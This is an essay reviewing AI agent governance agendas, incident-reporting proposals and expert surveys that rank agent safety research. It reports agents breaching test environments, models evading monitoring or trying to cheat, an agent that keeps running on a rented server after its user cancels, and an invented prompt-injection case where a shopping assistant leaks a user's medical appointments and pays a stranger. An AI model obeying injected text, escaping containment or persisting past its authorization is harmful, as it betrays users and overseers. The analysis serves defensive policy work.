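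Just Security discusses research on AI systems that could conduct cyber operations on their own at the level of sophisticated criminal groups. According to the research, operators could lose control of such a system because it pursues the wrong goal, an adversary exploits it, or several agents interact badly. A government that uses offensive agents therefore has to solve some of the same problems as a company that deploys a shopping agent, with much more at stake.

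### How incident reporting moved up the list

According to CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in July and August 2026 that agents had breached test environments or acted without authorization, in one case against Hugging Face.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had already proposed what reports of AI agent incidents should contain. It groups causes into system factors, such as training data; factors in the system's surroundings, such as a prompt injection; and errors of understanding, such as misreading a request. Investigators would need activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools to tell these apart.

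Incident reporting was a small part of CNAS's March reply, in which Hayum and colleagues asked CAISI to explore whether standard reporting could extend to online shops and social media sites. On July 27, less than a week after OpenAI's disclosure, CNAS (2026) named four immediate priorities: alignment research, risk management inside AI companies, better information flow, and more capacity for CAISI. The article quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, warning that incidents with no outside victim can stay hidden. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also recommends standard protocols for reporting incidents that involve models in internal use.

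The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave the subject similar weight. In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach exposed deep flaws in AI companies' security practices and the rules that govern them. On the day the paper came out, Mehta moderated a panel with Toner, who led the 2024 CSET report and now runs CSET. Three of the segments listed for CSIS's recording of the panel, *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*, are about incident reporting and take up about 12 of its 55 minutes. They cover the limits of current rules, compliance, and how to prevent abuse of a reporting system.

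In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) points out that the public learned of the breach only because both companies chose to disclose it. She thinks policy neglects internal use. The White House had begun to press companies to test models before release, but companies use their most advanced models internally long before that. She suggests running the same tests on a company's best internal models regularly, perhaps every quarter. In the longer term, she would borrow two practices from other industries: incident reporting, and resident examiners like the regulators who work inside large banks.

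In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators roughly this kind of access, but a company that grants access voluntarily can also limit it. Companies would find it harder to refuse an examiner with legal powers.

### Why existing laws missed the breach

California, New York and Illinois already had laws that require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents." Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why these laws might not cover the Hugging Face breach. The three laws use the same definition, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies only if all of these are true:

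- The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to produce such behavior.
- The incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought each condition was uncertain in this case and the last was the hardest to meet. Their doubts were justified. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold. OpenAI notified European Union authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

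The definition is also circular, because a company may not know whether a model deceived anyone, or whether catastrophe has become more likely, until someone investigates, and a report is meant to start that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or shows that safety or security measures failed. The Hugging Face breach would probably meet all three tests.

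"Unexpected" could be as hard to define as "deception," since a company can say that it expected almost anything. But mistakes matter less when the first report is only a short notice. Arnold and Llerena would let companies send details after dealing with the emergency, and would give officials powers to investigate serious cases. They also want agencies to be able to revise the list of reportable events as some become routine.

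Mandatory reporting could still make companies less open, as some participants in CSET's 2025 workshop feared. Arnold and Llerena propose reducing this effect by keeping reports confidential and letting companies combine and anonymize some of them. Anonymous totals would help a government count failures but would not help Hugging Face find out who had broken in, so whoever was harmed should probably get a separate notice.

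The executive branch acted in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live government website. A White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and chose an official to design a reporting process (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). Three agencies then published voluntary guidance with ten practices, from preparation to reporting (Townsend, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). But at the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

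Rules for the largest developers would also miss many agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want independent reporting to cover open models, which anyone can download and run, and agents people use every day. They cite a June finding that publicly available models could power a self-spreading program. No AI company would see such an incident in its own logs, so victims, security researchers and internet companies would need a way to report it.

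### Governance as a branch of cybersecurity

One objection to these agendas is that they reduce the governance of agents to cybersecurity. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) argues that a technically secure agent can still cause catastrophic harm through its behavior. The group builds credentials for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in a broader definition, but the point is sound. An agent that steers shoppers toward its own company's products, as Genasci Smith and colleagues fear, would not trigger a security alert.

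The objection is weaker against the individual documents. CAISI asked about security, and NIST, which conducts research and develops guidelines, could not have settled who pays for a mistaken purchase. Hayum and colleagues answered CAISI's questions and also covered alignment, which goes beyond protecting an agent from outsiders. Tang and Saadé devote much of their white paper to identity and responsibility. Replies could go further, as Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response* did by also discussing human control and the resilience of society. Some rights groups used their replies to point out other omissions.

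The danger comes later, if governments build institutions around security first and treat that as all of governance. Incident reporting could develop this way. A duty to report only breaches and loss of control would have covered the Hugging Face case, but not an agent that works as designed and overcharges thousands of travelers by a few dollars each. The gap would be hard to notice because the official record would contain only security incidents. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring reports of serious financial and privacy harms from the start, even if those reports go to a consumer protection agency.

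Some critics argue nearly the opposite, that policymakers have paid too little attention to ordinary security. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the testing failures came from faulty test environments, which years-old standards would have prevented. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, blames self-serving hype about an AI "going rogue" for steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. If they are right, Congress needs companies to follow familiar rules more than it needs a new field of governance. Thallam still thinks Congress could plausibly create an incident-reporting system.

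Better isolation probably would have prevented the breach, but it would not have explained why the models tried to cheat or shown whether they would do so again with authorized access. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for IST, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. This matters most outside the laboratory. A company can isolate a test, but an agent that books flights needs access to the airline's website and the traveler's money, so its safeguards have to work while it has that access.

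## Expert rankings of urgency and neglect

Most of these agendas list questions without ranking them, so they give little help to a foundation deciding which work on governing agents to fund. A few groups have tried to rank AI research or AI risks by polling experts, but their lists cover AI in general, and only a few entries concern agents.

### How IAPS scored 105 research areas

IAPS asked specialists a question close to the foundation's. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues collected ratings of 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. They invited 515 researchers, mostly people who had written papers in these areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. They deliberately left out governance and policy, so the rankings cover tools for monitoring agents but not liability rules.

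Each respondent chose the subjects they knew. For every area within a subject, they marked how far they agreed with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra money over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

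O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. An area with 4.5 for importance and 2.5 for tractability scores 11.25, while one with 3.5 and 4 scores 14. A fairly important problem can therefore rank above a very important one if money is more likely to help with the first.

Low tractability can push an important area far down the ranking. O'Brien and colleagues' survey included "access control and interface hardening", which here means protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, rather than limiting what an agent may do. It tied for third in importance, with 4.75, but its tractability was only 2.75. This gave it a promise score of 13.06, which ranked 44th out of 76 areas.

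The formula also treats levels of agreement as if they were amounts. The lowest answer is 1, not 0, so an area with 5 for importance and 1 for tractability would still score 5, even though everyone strongly disagreed that the money would help. Two experts might both answer 5 for importance even if one is sure that the area would cut the risk by a tenth and the other is sure that it would cut it by half. A score of 20 therefore doesn't mean twice the value of a score of 10. The scores are more useful for sorting areas into rough groups.

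### Where agents came

Research on forecasting which new abilities models gain as they grow came first, with 21.25. Next were tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22) and tests for deception and similar behavior (20.19). Automated tools for monitoring agents came fourth. The areas most relevant to agents were spread through the rest of the list:

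| Place out of 76 | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| 7 | Measuring how agents treat each other | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security in groups of agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |
| 11 | Safety and unexpected abilities in groups of agents | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 |
| 16 | Transparency and communication between agents | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
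| 17 | Detecting and preventing collusion | 4.43 | 3.80 | 16.83 |
| 18 | Network effects and destabilizing dynamics | 4.33 | 3.83 | 16.61 |
| 20 | Whether particular tools are safe to give agents | 4.11 | 3.89 | 15.99 |
| 26 | Agents with vague or shifting goals | 4.17 | 3.67 | 15.28 |
| 46 | Agents that keep learning | 3.67 | 3.56 | 13.04 |
| 51 | Defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 |

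All six areas of multi-agent research ranked in the top 18. They largely overlap with the failures that Hammond and colleagues classified. The specialists ranked designing ways to make agents cooperate lower, placing work on incentives between agents 56th and work on the rules and communication that would produce fair outcomes 64th.

This fits a wider preference for testing over fixing. O'Brien and colleagues count nine of the top 15 areas as evaluation, detection or monitoring. The question the experts were asked partly explains the preference, since a team can build a test and show that it works in two years, while a new way to make agents cooperate might take longer.

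Prompt injection's low ranking is surprising, because Joshi and CNAS both treat it as a central problem. Only four people rated the area. The definition of severe harm probably mattered too, because a hijacked shopping agent wouldn't kill 100 people and is unlikely to cause $10 billion in damage. The tractability rating of 3.25 is more consistent with the agendas, since CNAS doesn't expect developers to eliminate the problem through training.

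O'Brien and colleagues say that their list of the 15 most promising areas includes only those that average at least 4 on both questions. But the list includes safety in groups of agents, which averages 3.86 on tractability, and understanding how models reason, which averages 3.50. Applying the rule strictly would replace these two with communication between agents and methods for accommodating several sets of values. Either way, three of the 15 areas are about multi-agent research.

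Some respondents commented that they wanted more funding for agent monitoring, but noted that it overlaps with surveillance and thought funders should favor monitoring outside direct government control. CSET's workshop had found the same conflict between visibility and privacy.

### Important, but not for $10 million

Eight areas got at least 4 for importance and lost at least a full point on tractability:

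| Area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Access control for model weights | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Supply-chain integrity: checking where hardware and software come from | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Understanding how models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing models from copying their own weights elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Securing stored weights and the keys that protect them | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing: hardware that hides data and weights while in use | 4.57 | 3.43 |
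| Detecting tampered models and poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 |

O'Brien and colleagues also list a ninth, a training method called iterated distillation and amplification, but its gap is smaller, at 0.78.

Most of the eight are about security and affect agents indirectly. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it as an agent without its developer's monitoring.

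"Not tractable" is a little too strong for most of the eight, since only two averaged below 3, the neutral answer, and the other six fell between neutral and agreement. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programs for security work of this kind, lasting two to five years and with more than $10 million. That makes sense for engineering problems such as supply chains, where the work is expensive but familiar. But nobody asked the experts how much money would be enough. A problem that needs $200 million and one that no amount of money would solve can get the same tractability score, though a government ought to treat them very differently.

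### How much three people can decide

The area in first place got three ratings for importance, all of them 5, and four for tractability. If one of the importance ratings had been a 4, the area would have scored 19.83 and come third. If one had been a 3, it would have scored 18.42 and come sixth.

The score for agent monitoring is better supported, because nine people rated it and they agreed more than most groups did. Even so, the spread of their answers implies a margin of about 3 points on either side of its score of 19.70, if importance and tractability ratings vary independently. The top 16 areas all scored between 17 and 21.25. The survey is therefore good evidence that specialists put agent monitoring near the top, but weak evidence that it belongs fourth rather than tenth.

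Different people also rated different areas. Interpretability researchers may score more harshly than evaluations researchers, and the ranking can't distinguish harsh scoring from low promise. O'Brien and colleagues found that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions, and they call this a strong signal for funders. But the result is unsurprising, because most of the invited researchers had chosen to work on these areas, and people rarely spend years on a problem they consider unimportant or hopeless.

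The survey also doesn't rank some of the subjects that rights-focused agendas emphasize most. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas unranked, including every area under privacy, fairness, ethics and accountability, because too few people rated them. These included new privacy risks from agents and tools for auditing AI systems. They had invited specialists in all the subjects in roughly equal numbers, and in February 2025 they wrote to 45 more people to fill gaps. Among the respondents who gave their field, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science and 7% in policy or governance. Privacy's absence from the ranked table therefore doesn't mean that experts considered it a low priority.

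### Irregular's two lists

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* summarizes an agenda that the company wrote with the research organization RAND and several other groups. More than 20 experts from AI companies, other industries, government and universities contributed ideas. The agenda has four themes, which are governing agents under attack, strategy and policy, coordination between companies and government, and security engineering.

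Irregular and its partners publish separate lists of the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective priorities instead of combining their criteria into one score. The cost-effective priorities are basics the field still lacks, such as shared resources, protocols for assessing security, and practices for responding to incidents. The most important priorities tend to need a government or several large institutions, for example in partnerships with AI companies, or difficult research, such as making confidential computing practical for wide use. Many of these are also among the hardest to carry out.

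Separate lists for importance and cost-effectiveness are better for readers with different budgets. Under the IAPS formula, an area that scores 4.5 for importance and 2.5 for tractability ends up in the middle of a long table, where few people will notice it. On separate lists, it could be near the top for importance and absent for cost-effectiveness, so a government could fund it and a small foundation could skip it.

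The criteria also differ. Tractability is how far a given sum of money would advance the work. Cost-effectiveness usually means benefit per dollar, which already depends on how important the problem is, so multiplying Irregular's two rankings together would count importance twice.

The ratings of confidential computing provide a rough check, because IAPS's specialists also rated it as important but hard to advance with $10 million. The agreement is encouraging, although both groups included many security specialists. Irregular also sells services to AI companies and governments, so it benefits if they spend more on AI security.

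### The MIT-led study of 24 risks

The largest of these studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), ranks risks rather than research. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included people from the British and Korean AI safety institutes, national governments, universities and large companies.

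For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, then assuming they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

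Some experts changed their minds after reading other people's comments. One had rated schools and universities as minimally vulnerable to problems between agents, but raised the rating to highly vulnerable because students, teachers and administrators all use AI tools that could combine sensitive data or repeat each other's mistakes.

The five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (a race to release AI systems quickly), weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and false information. Their averages range from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means little. For each of 18 of the 24 risks, the experts on average estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes.

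Agents don't have a category of their own. Saeri and colleagues took their 24 risks from an existing catalogue that sorts risks mainly by the kind of harm, and only "multi-agent risks" is specifically about agents. The other ways an agent can go wrong are scattered through the list. The categories in this table are inferred from the study's definitions:

| What goes wrong | Likely category | Where it ranks |
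|---|---|---|
| Agents collude, or one failure spreads to others | Multi-agent risks | Outside the top five for severity |
| A webpage hijacks a shopping agent | AI security vulnerabilities | Outside the top five |
| An agent buys $31 eggs without asking | Lack of capability or robustness | Outside the top five |
| A company hands its main decisions to agents | Loss of human agency | Outside the top five |
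| An agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it | AI misalignment | Outside the top five |
| Criminals use agents to break into a hospital | Weapons and cyberattacks | Top five, with a 21% chance of catastrophe |
| An agent becomes able to copy itself and hack other systems | Dangerous capabilities | Top five, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe |

The experts worried most about what a very capable agent, or someone using one, could do, and less about ordinary failures. This is partly because of the scale, since a hijacked purchase is unlikely to be a catastrophe.

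Multi-agent risks ranked low even though 109 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in them, compared with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks. Some of the experts' comments suggest why. One described multi-agent systems as more a catalyst for other risks than a risk in themselves. If that's right, much of the harm they cause will be counted under cyberattacks or privacy, and a separate score for multi-agent risks will understate how much they matter. Another expected people to lose track of millions of agents while depending on them too heavily to switch them off.

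Saeri and colleagues also let everyone choose up to three risks that concerned them most, whatever their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but the panel was far from agreement. Only 26.8% of the experts chose this risk, compared with the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked three risks at random. Multi-agent risks were again outside the top five. Overreliance on AI came eighth among these concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may weigh risks outside their expertise differently, or care about things that the severity scale doesn't measure.

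Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, and they acknowledge that their ranking reflects perceived danger, not the value of acting. Funders therefore can't tell from the study what to support. The study also doesn't contradict IAPS's survey, because work on a less dangerous problem can still be a better use of $10 million.

They also admit that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and that specialists often give higher odds to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. About 79% of the panelists who gave their region were in Europe or North America.

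The study is also limited as a check on the agendas because some of the same people contributed to both. Noam Kolt and Anka Reuel took part in the study, and Janet Egan of CNAS and Jacob Pratt and Madhulika Srikumar of Partnership on AI are among the paper's 188 authors, many of whom were also panelists. It is reasonable for researchers to poll people who write agendas on agents, since they know the subject, but agreement between an agenda and a survey comes partly from the same people giving their views in both.

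### Agents in the Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out in July after a meeting in May. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as staff of government institutes. Casper, who led the first AI Agent Index, was one of the lead writers, and Alan Chan and Srikumar contributed.

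The contributors set out priorities for seven policy areas, one of which is agents in the economy. They want research on six things:

- designing agents to operate safely, and confining them so that mistakes stay contained
- benchmarks that come closer to how reliable agents are in real use
- defenses against prompt injection
- monitoring agents while they run, with the ability to intervene
- adversarial testing of several agents working together
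- infrastructure to identify agents and trace their actions

The contributors give no scores and don't rank the six or the seven areas, so "priority" here means inclusion on a list. Prompt injection is one of the six priorities for agents, though it came 51st in the IAPS survey. The contributors have a different reason for caring about agents, pointing out that concerns about reliability and security are holding back adoption. By that standard, a weakness that makes companies afraid to deploy agents is a serious problem even if it causes no deaths. The timing may also have mattered, because the IAPS survey closed in March 2025, before most of the growth in the use of agents.

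A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs, making its identity traceable, and being able to interrupt it. The contributors admit that the evidence behind the principles varies. Some principles already have tools that work across different products, while those on multi-agent systems and on managing components from many suppliers are still being researched. This helps the case for funding multi-agent research, since IAPS's specialists thought $10 million could make a difference there and the Singapore contributors say much of the work remains.

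The contributors also observe that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. In those cases, developers had too little reason to use the methods, and more research funding would not have helped. None of the surveys measured this neglect of existing methods.

### From 3,000 papers to 21

IAPS's field guide called agent governance relatively neglected, and counting papers is the obvious way to check. Raji and Bashir searched Google Scholar, the ACM Digital Library, SSRN, JSTOR and the AAAI's collections for work from 2020 to 2025, using terms such as "agentic AI governance." They narrowed the results in four steps:

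| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | | More than 3,000 |
| Keep papers on AI governance | More than 2,000 | 995 |
| Drop work on physical machines, such as drones and self-driving cars | 552 | 443 |
| Drop work on generative, conversational and traditional AI | 389 | 54 |
| Drop work without peer review | 33 | 21 |

The final step removed 61% of the remaining sources, leaving 21 papers. Raji and Bashir wanted reliable sources, which is defensible for a summary of established findings but wrong for measuring neglect, because a think tank's report is still work on the problem. Counting only the 21 papers would make the field look less than half the size that their own search had found.

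The loss also isn't random, because most of the agendas on agents come from think tanks and advocacy groups, which rarely use academic peer review. The agendas from CSET, IAPS, CDT and Partnership on AI are missing from the 21, though Raji and Bashir don't say which step removed which works. The list does include *Visibility into AI Agents* and Kolt's *Governing AI Agents*. A reader of the 21 would learn a good deal about legal theory and much less about what groups outside universities want governments to do.

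The filter wasn't entirely consistent, because three of the 21 are articles in American law reviews, including Kolt's. Students edit most of those journals and choose the articles, usually without the peer review that scientific journals require. Kolt's article deserves inclusion, but so do some of the excluded reports.

Raji and Bashir label the method of each of the 21 papers and describe only one as empirical, a study of what practitioners think about governing agents in business processes. Nearly all the rest are conceptual papers, legal analyses or technical proposals. This suggests that research on whether the proposed measures work was scarce in 2025, which matches Pratt and Khan's complaint. That gap is more useful for a funder to know about than the total number of papers.

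The total depends heavily on who is counting. Someone could cite a total of 21 as proof of neglect, or the 321 sources behind *When Agent Governance Helps* as proof that the field is crowded.

### What a measure of neglect would need

Neglect matters to a funder because early money usually does more than later money. A common simplification is that progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of total spending, so if the problem already gets S dollars, an extra x dollars buys progress in proportion to ln((S + x)/S). Under this assumption, an extra $10 million buys about 0.10 units of progress on a problem that already gets $100 million, and about 1.10 units on one that gets $5 million. If the two problems were equally important, the money would do more than 11 times as much good on the neglected one.

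The IAPS survey partly captures this because its tractability question is about additional money. An expert who knew an area was already well funded should have given it a lower score. But O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask what respondents knew about existing funding or tell them how much there was.

Their claim that tests for dangerous capabilities are still short of money is uncertain. Five of the 31 respondents who favored such work named a lack of funding for talented researchers as the main obstacle. But they also report that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had given $25 million for benchmarks of agents on realistic tasks, two and a half times the sum in their question.

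The size of the problem changes as well. Raji and Bashir cite a KPMG survey in which the share of organizations deploying agents rose from about 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third. Among their 21 papers, one dates from 2024 and 16 from 2025. These figures don't establish that neglect is falling, even though the number of papers grew faster than the use of agents. A count that starts at one can't support a growth rate, and conceptual papers do little to help companies handle failures such as an agent deleting a database.

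Headcounts and budgets would be easy to collect. Alongside its questions on importance and tractability, the next survey could include questions on how many people work full time in each specialist's area and roughly how much money it gets. Researchers in a small field usually know most of the others in it, so their estimates would probably be better than any count of search results.

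## Security and rights priorities compared

The expert surveys give little help in comparing security with privacy, because too few people rated the privacy research for IAPS to rank it. The agendas themselves allow a more direct comparison. These seven deal with agents in general:

| Agenda | What counts as an agent | How it sorts the subject | Readers | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and colleagues, CSET, 2024 | A matter of degree, on four scales | By type of measure, with technical measures sorted again by objective | Policymakers | None |
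| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025 | Four properties, each graded from 0 to 5 | By property of the agent | Developers, policymakers and the public | None |
| Kraprayoon and colleagues, IAPS, 2025 | A system that reaches a goal with almost no human guidance on the steps | By intended outcome | Newcomers to the field | None, though they call all six questions urgent |
| Joshi, CDT, 2025 | A system that plans and carries out tasks for users with growing autonomy | By subject, from hacking to responsibility for harm | Developers | None |
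| Pratt and Khan, Partnership on AI, 2025 | Partly open, since the first question is how agents differ from other AI | By what governments need to learn | Policymakers and researchers | An order of work: evidence first, prescriptive rules later |
| Hayum and colleagues, CNAS, 2026 | A system that plans and acts on real-world systems with minimal human oversight | By CAISI's questions | CAISI | None |
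| Tang and Saadé, IST, 2026 | Software with varying autonomy that can carry out multi-step tasks | By challenge: identity, responsibility and security | Policymakers and industry leaders | None, though participants in IST's workshop called security the most urgent issue |

None of the seven documents ranks its questions by importance, so the only evidence of their priorities is what they include and how much space they give it, and that evidence is weak. Joshi lists hacking first and privacy second, but a numbered list isn't necessarily a ranking. Only Joshi's essay, which focuses on rights, and the CNAS reply, which focuses on security, fit the labels neatly, so any claim about two kinds of agenda also has to hold for documents outside this table.

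### One measure under several headings

The same measure can appear under quite different headings:

| Measure | Toner and colleagues | Kraprayoon and colleagues | Hayum and colleagues | Joshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Control, and again under security and privacy | Security and robustness | A limit on the damage a hijacker can do | Closest to the question on user control |
| Activity logs | Visibility | Visibility | Evidence for investigating a break-in | Closest to the question of whether agents report accurately |
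| Agent IDs | Visibility | Visibility | A way for agents to verify each other | An open question about anonymity and free expression |
| Privacy | Part of an objective, paired with security | A limit on other measures | A limit on what providers may keep | A question of its own |

Toner and colleagues list access control twice. This is useful because it includes the bank, which has to check that an agent acts for the person it names and that this person authorized the action. The IAPS guide lists access control only under security, so a reader may think about intruders and forget the bank.

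Hayum and colleagues want tamper-proof records of an agent's actions, reasoning, tool use and data flows. Joshi wants users to know what the agent did and why. A log that satisfies an investigator could run to thousands of lines, so it would not by itself give users the explanation Joshi wants.

Whether agent IDs are treated as a security issue or a rights issue can change their design. In a February concept paper on agent identity, NIST (2026) asked about identification, authorization, auditing and non-repudiation (ensuring that nobody can later deny having done something). Engineers who start from that list will want an ID that can be traced to an accountable person, while those who start from Joshi's question will want one that reveals as little about that person as possible.

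### An invented case

In this invented example, Marta asks her AI assistant to order a water filter. The assistant can read her email, which it uses to track deliveries, and can pay with her card. It opens an unfamiliar shop's website, which contains hidden instructions to search her mailbox for "appointment," paste the results into the shop's contact form, and pay a stranger a $240 "verification fee." The assistant follows all of them. Marta notices the payment the next morning but does not know that a stranger has also learned about her two visits to an oncology clinic and one to a psychiatrist.

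The entries in this table are inferences from what each document emphasizes:

| Who is asking | First question | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Toner and colleagues | Does a record show whether Marta, the assistant or the webpage caused the payment? | How to weigh that record against the privacy of her mailbox |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How much could the assistant do alone, and did anyone supervise it accordingly? | The webpage, since a profile describes only the agent |
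| Kraprayoon and colleagues | Which failed, the security measures or the control measures? | Whether the assistant needed her whole mailbox to buy a filter |
| Joshi | How had the developer tested the assistant against hostile pages? | What the payment company and the shop's web host should have done |
| Pratt and Khan | How often does this happen, and will the market fix it? | Who repays Marta |
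| Hayum and colleagues | What could the assistant read, what could it do, and what was the worst a hijacker could achieve? | Who repays Marta, and what the developer itself may do with her email |
| Tang and Saadé | How did authority to pay pass from Marta to the assistant? | The leak, which involved no unusual payment |

The CNAS reply gives the most detailed proposal for preventing the harm, which is to make the assistant commit to a plan before it opens any webpage. Here the plan would be to find a filter, compare prices and pay the shop. None of these steps involves reading the mailbox, so the appointments stay private. The payment is harder to protect because it is part of the plan, and the text could still change the recipient or the amount. Allowing payments only to recipients Marta has paid before would stop the stranger, but it would also stop her from buying anything at a new shop.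 A $50 limit would block the fee but still allow a theft of $49.

Toner and colleagues suggest a simpler safeguard, having the agent check with its user before acting on outside instructions. This works only if the agent recognizes hidden text as an outside instruction, which a successful prompt injection prevents.

Approval rules could also protect the wrong thing. Most developers would probably have the assistant ask before paying, since payments are obviously consequential, but let it fill in a contact form without asking. Yet the card company may return the $240, and the stranger will still know about the appointments. Hayum and colleagues contrast draft emails, which a user can take back, with irreversible steps such as fund transfers. Joshi mentions an agent sending a sensitive email too early, which is closer to Marta's problem. A better rule would also require approval before an assistant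 sends personal information to a new recipient.

It is unclear how Marta would learn about the leak. Hayum and colleagues suggest attaching an "agent intention statement" to each agent so that monitors can compare its behavior with its stated purpose. A shopping assistant that searches a mailbox for medical appointments would stand out, but the alert would go to the company that runs the monitor. Joshi asks how developers make sure that agents tell users what they have done. That is the right question for Marta, although nobody can rely on a hijacked assistant to report the hijacking.

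Two changes to the case separate the labels more clearly. In the first, there is no hostile page. The assistant buys the right filter, but its developer infers from the appointments that Marta may have cancer and sells advertising based on that inference. Joshi's question about user data covers this directly. The monitoring that Hayum and colleagues describe would raise no alarm, because the assistant did what its developer designed it to do.

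In the second, Marta cancels her subscription, but the assistant has already used her card to rent a server and keeps running there. Hayum and colleagues discuss this kind of agent at some length. In his questions about control, Joshi assumes the user can still pause or overrule the agent.

### Where the two kinds of agenda agree

Both start with prompt injection. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed replies to CAISI for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. They found consensus that the top threat is indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text is in material the agent reads for itself, as in Marta's case. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others argued for at least one layer of fixed-rule enforcement outside the model. Joshi and the CNAS authors both want to know how defenses hold up when attackers adapt, so a developer could largely satisfy both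 by publishing the results of such tests.

The rights group Privacy International also makes a security argument in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, warning that the data agents collect will become a target. Marta would have lost less if the assistant had been able to read only messages about deliveries. The same software setting that limits access is a privacy measure against the developer and a security measure against the shop.

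Both kinds of agenda also call for human approval of consequential actions. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, several companies asked for human oversight that increases with an agent's autonomy and the stakes. Docusign gave the example of a $1 million contract renewal with no checkpoint.

There is less agreement about responsibility for harm. Joshi asks who will be responsible for a financial loss or a wrong diagnosis, and what will make companies accept responsibility if they don't do so voluntarily. Hayum and colleagues rely mostly on reputation. They argue that if customers could verify who built an agent, developers of badly aligned or easily hijacked agents would lose business, which would drive "a race to the top." But customers can respond only to failures they can see, and Marta saw the payment but didn't see the leak.

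However, technical guidance may determine who pays. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect NIST's voluntary standards to become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence suits, and to be used in government purchasing and insurance. If NIST recommended a fixed rule on payment recipients and Marta's developer had left it out, her lawyer would have a much easier case. CSET's workshop made a similar prediction about companies' voluntary commitments.

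Existing definitions of a security incident are also a problem for both sides. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft told CAISI that federal definitions don't fit an authorized agent that causes harm. Marta had given the assistant access to her email account herself, so nobody broke in. A definition that covered authorized agents would help security teams count cases like hers. Depending on the wording, it might also cover the developer's use of her appointments for advertising, which rights groups would want and companies would probably resist.

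### Where they differ

Security and rights priorities differ most over who may read an agent's records. The CNAS proposal by Hayum and colleagues for a minimum retention period would work against contracts in which AI providers promise to store nothing. The Open Markets Institute wants strong protection against surveillance for everyone, modeled on the data protections that corporate users of agents already get. The CNAS proposal would therefore weaken a protection that the institute might extend to the whole public.

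A compromise is possible because the institute also wants agents audited, which requires some records, and the CNAS proposal leaves out the content of messages. In Marta's case, behavioral data would show that the assistant opened the shop's page, searched her mailbox and submitted a form. This would reveal the leak without storing her appointments a second time.

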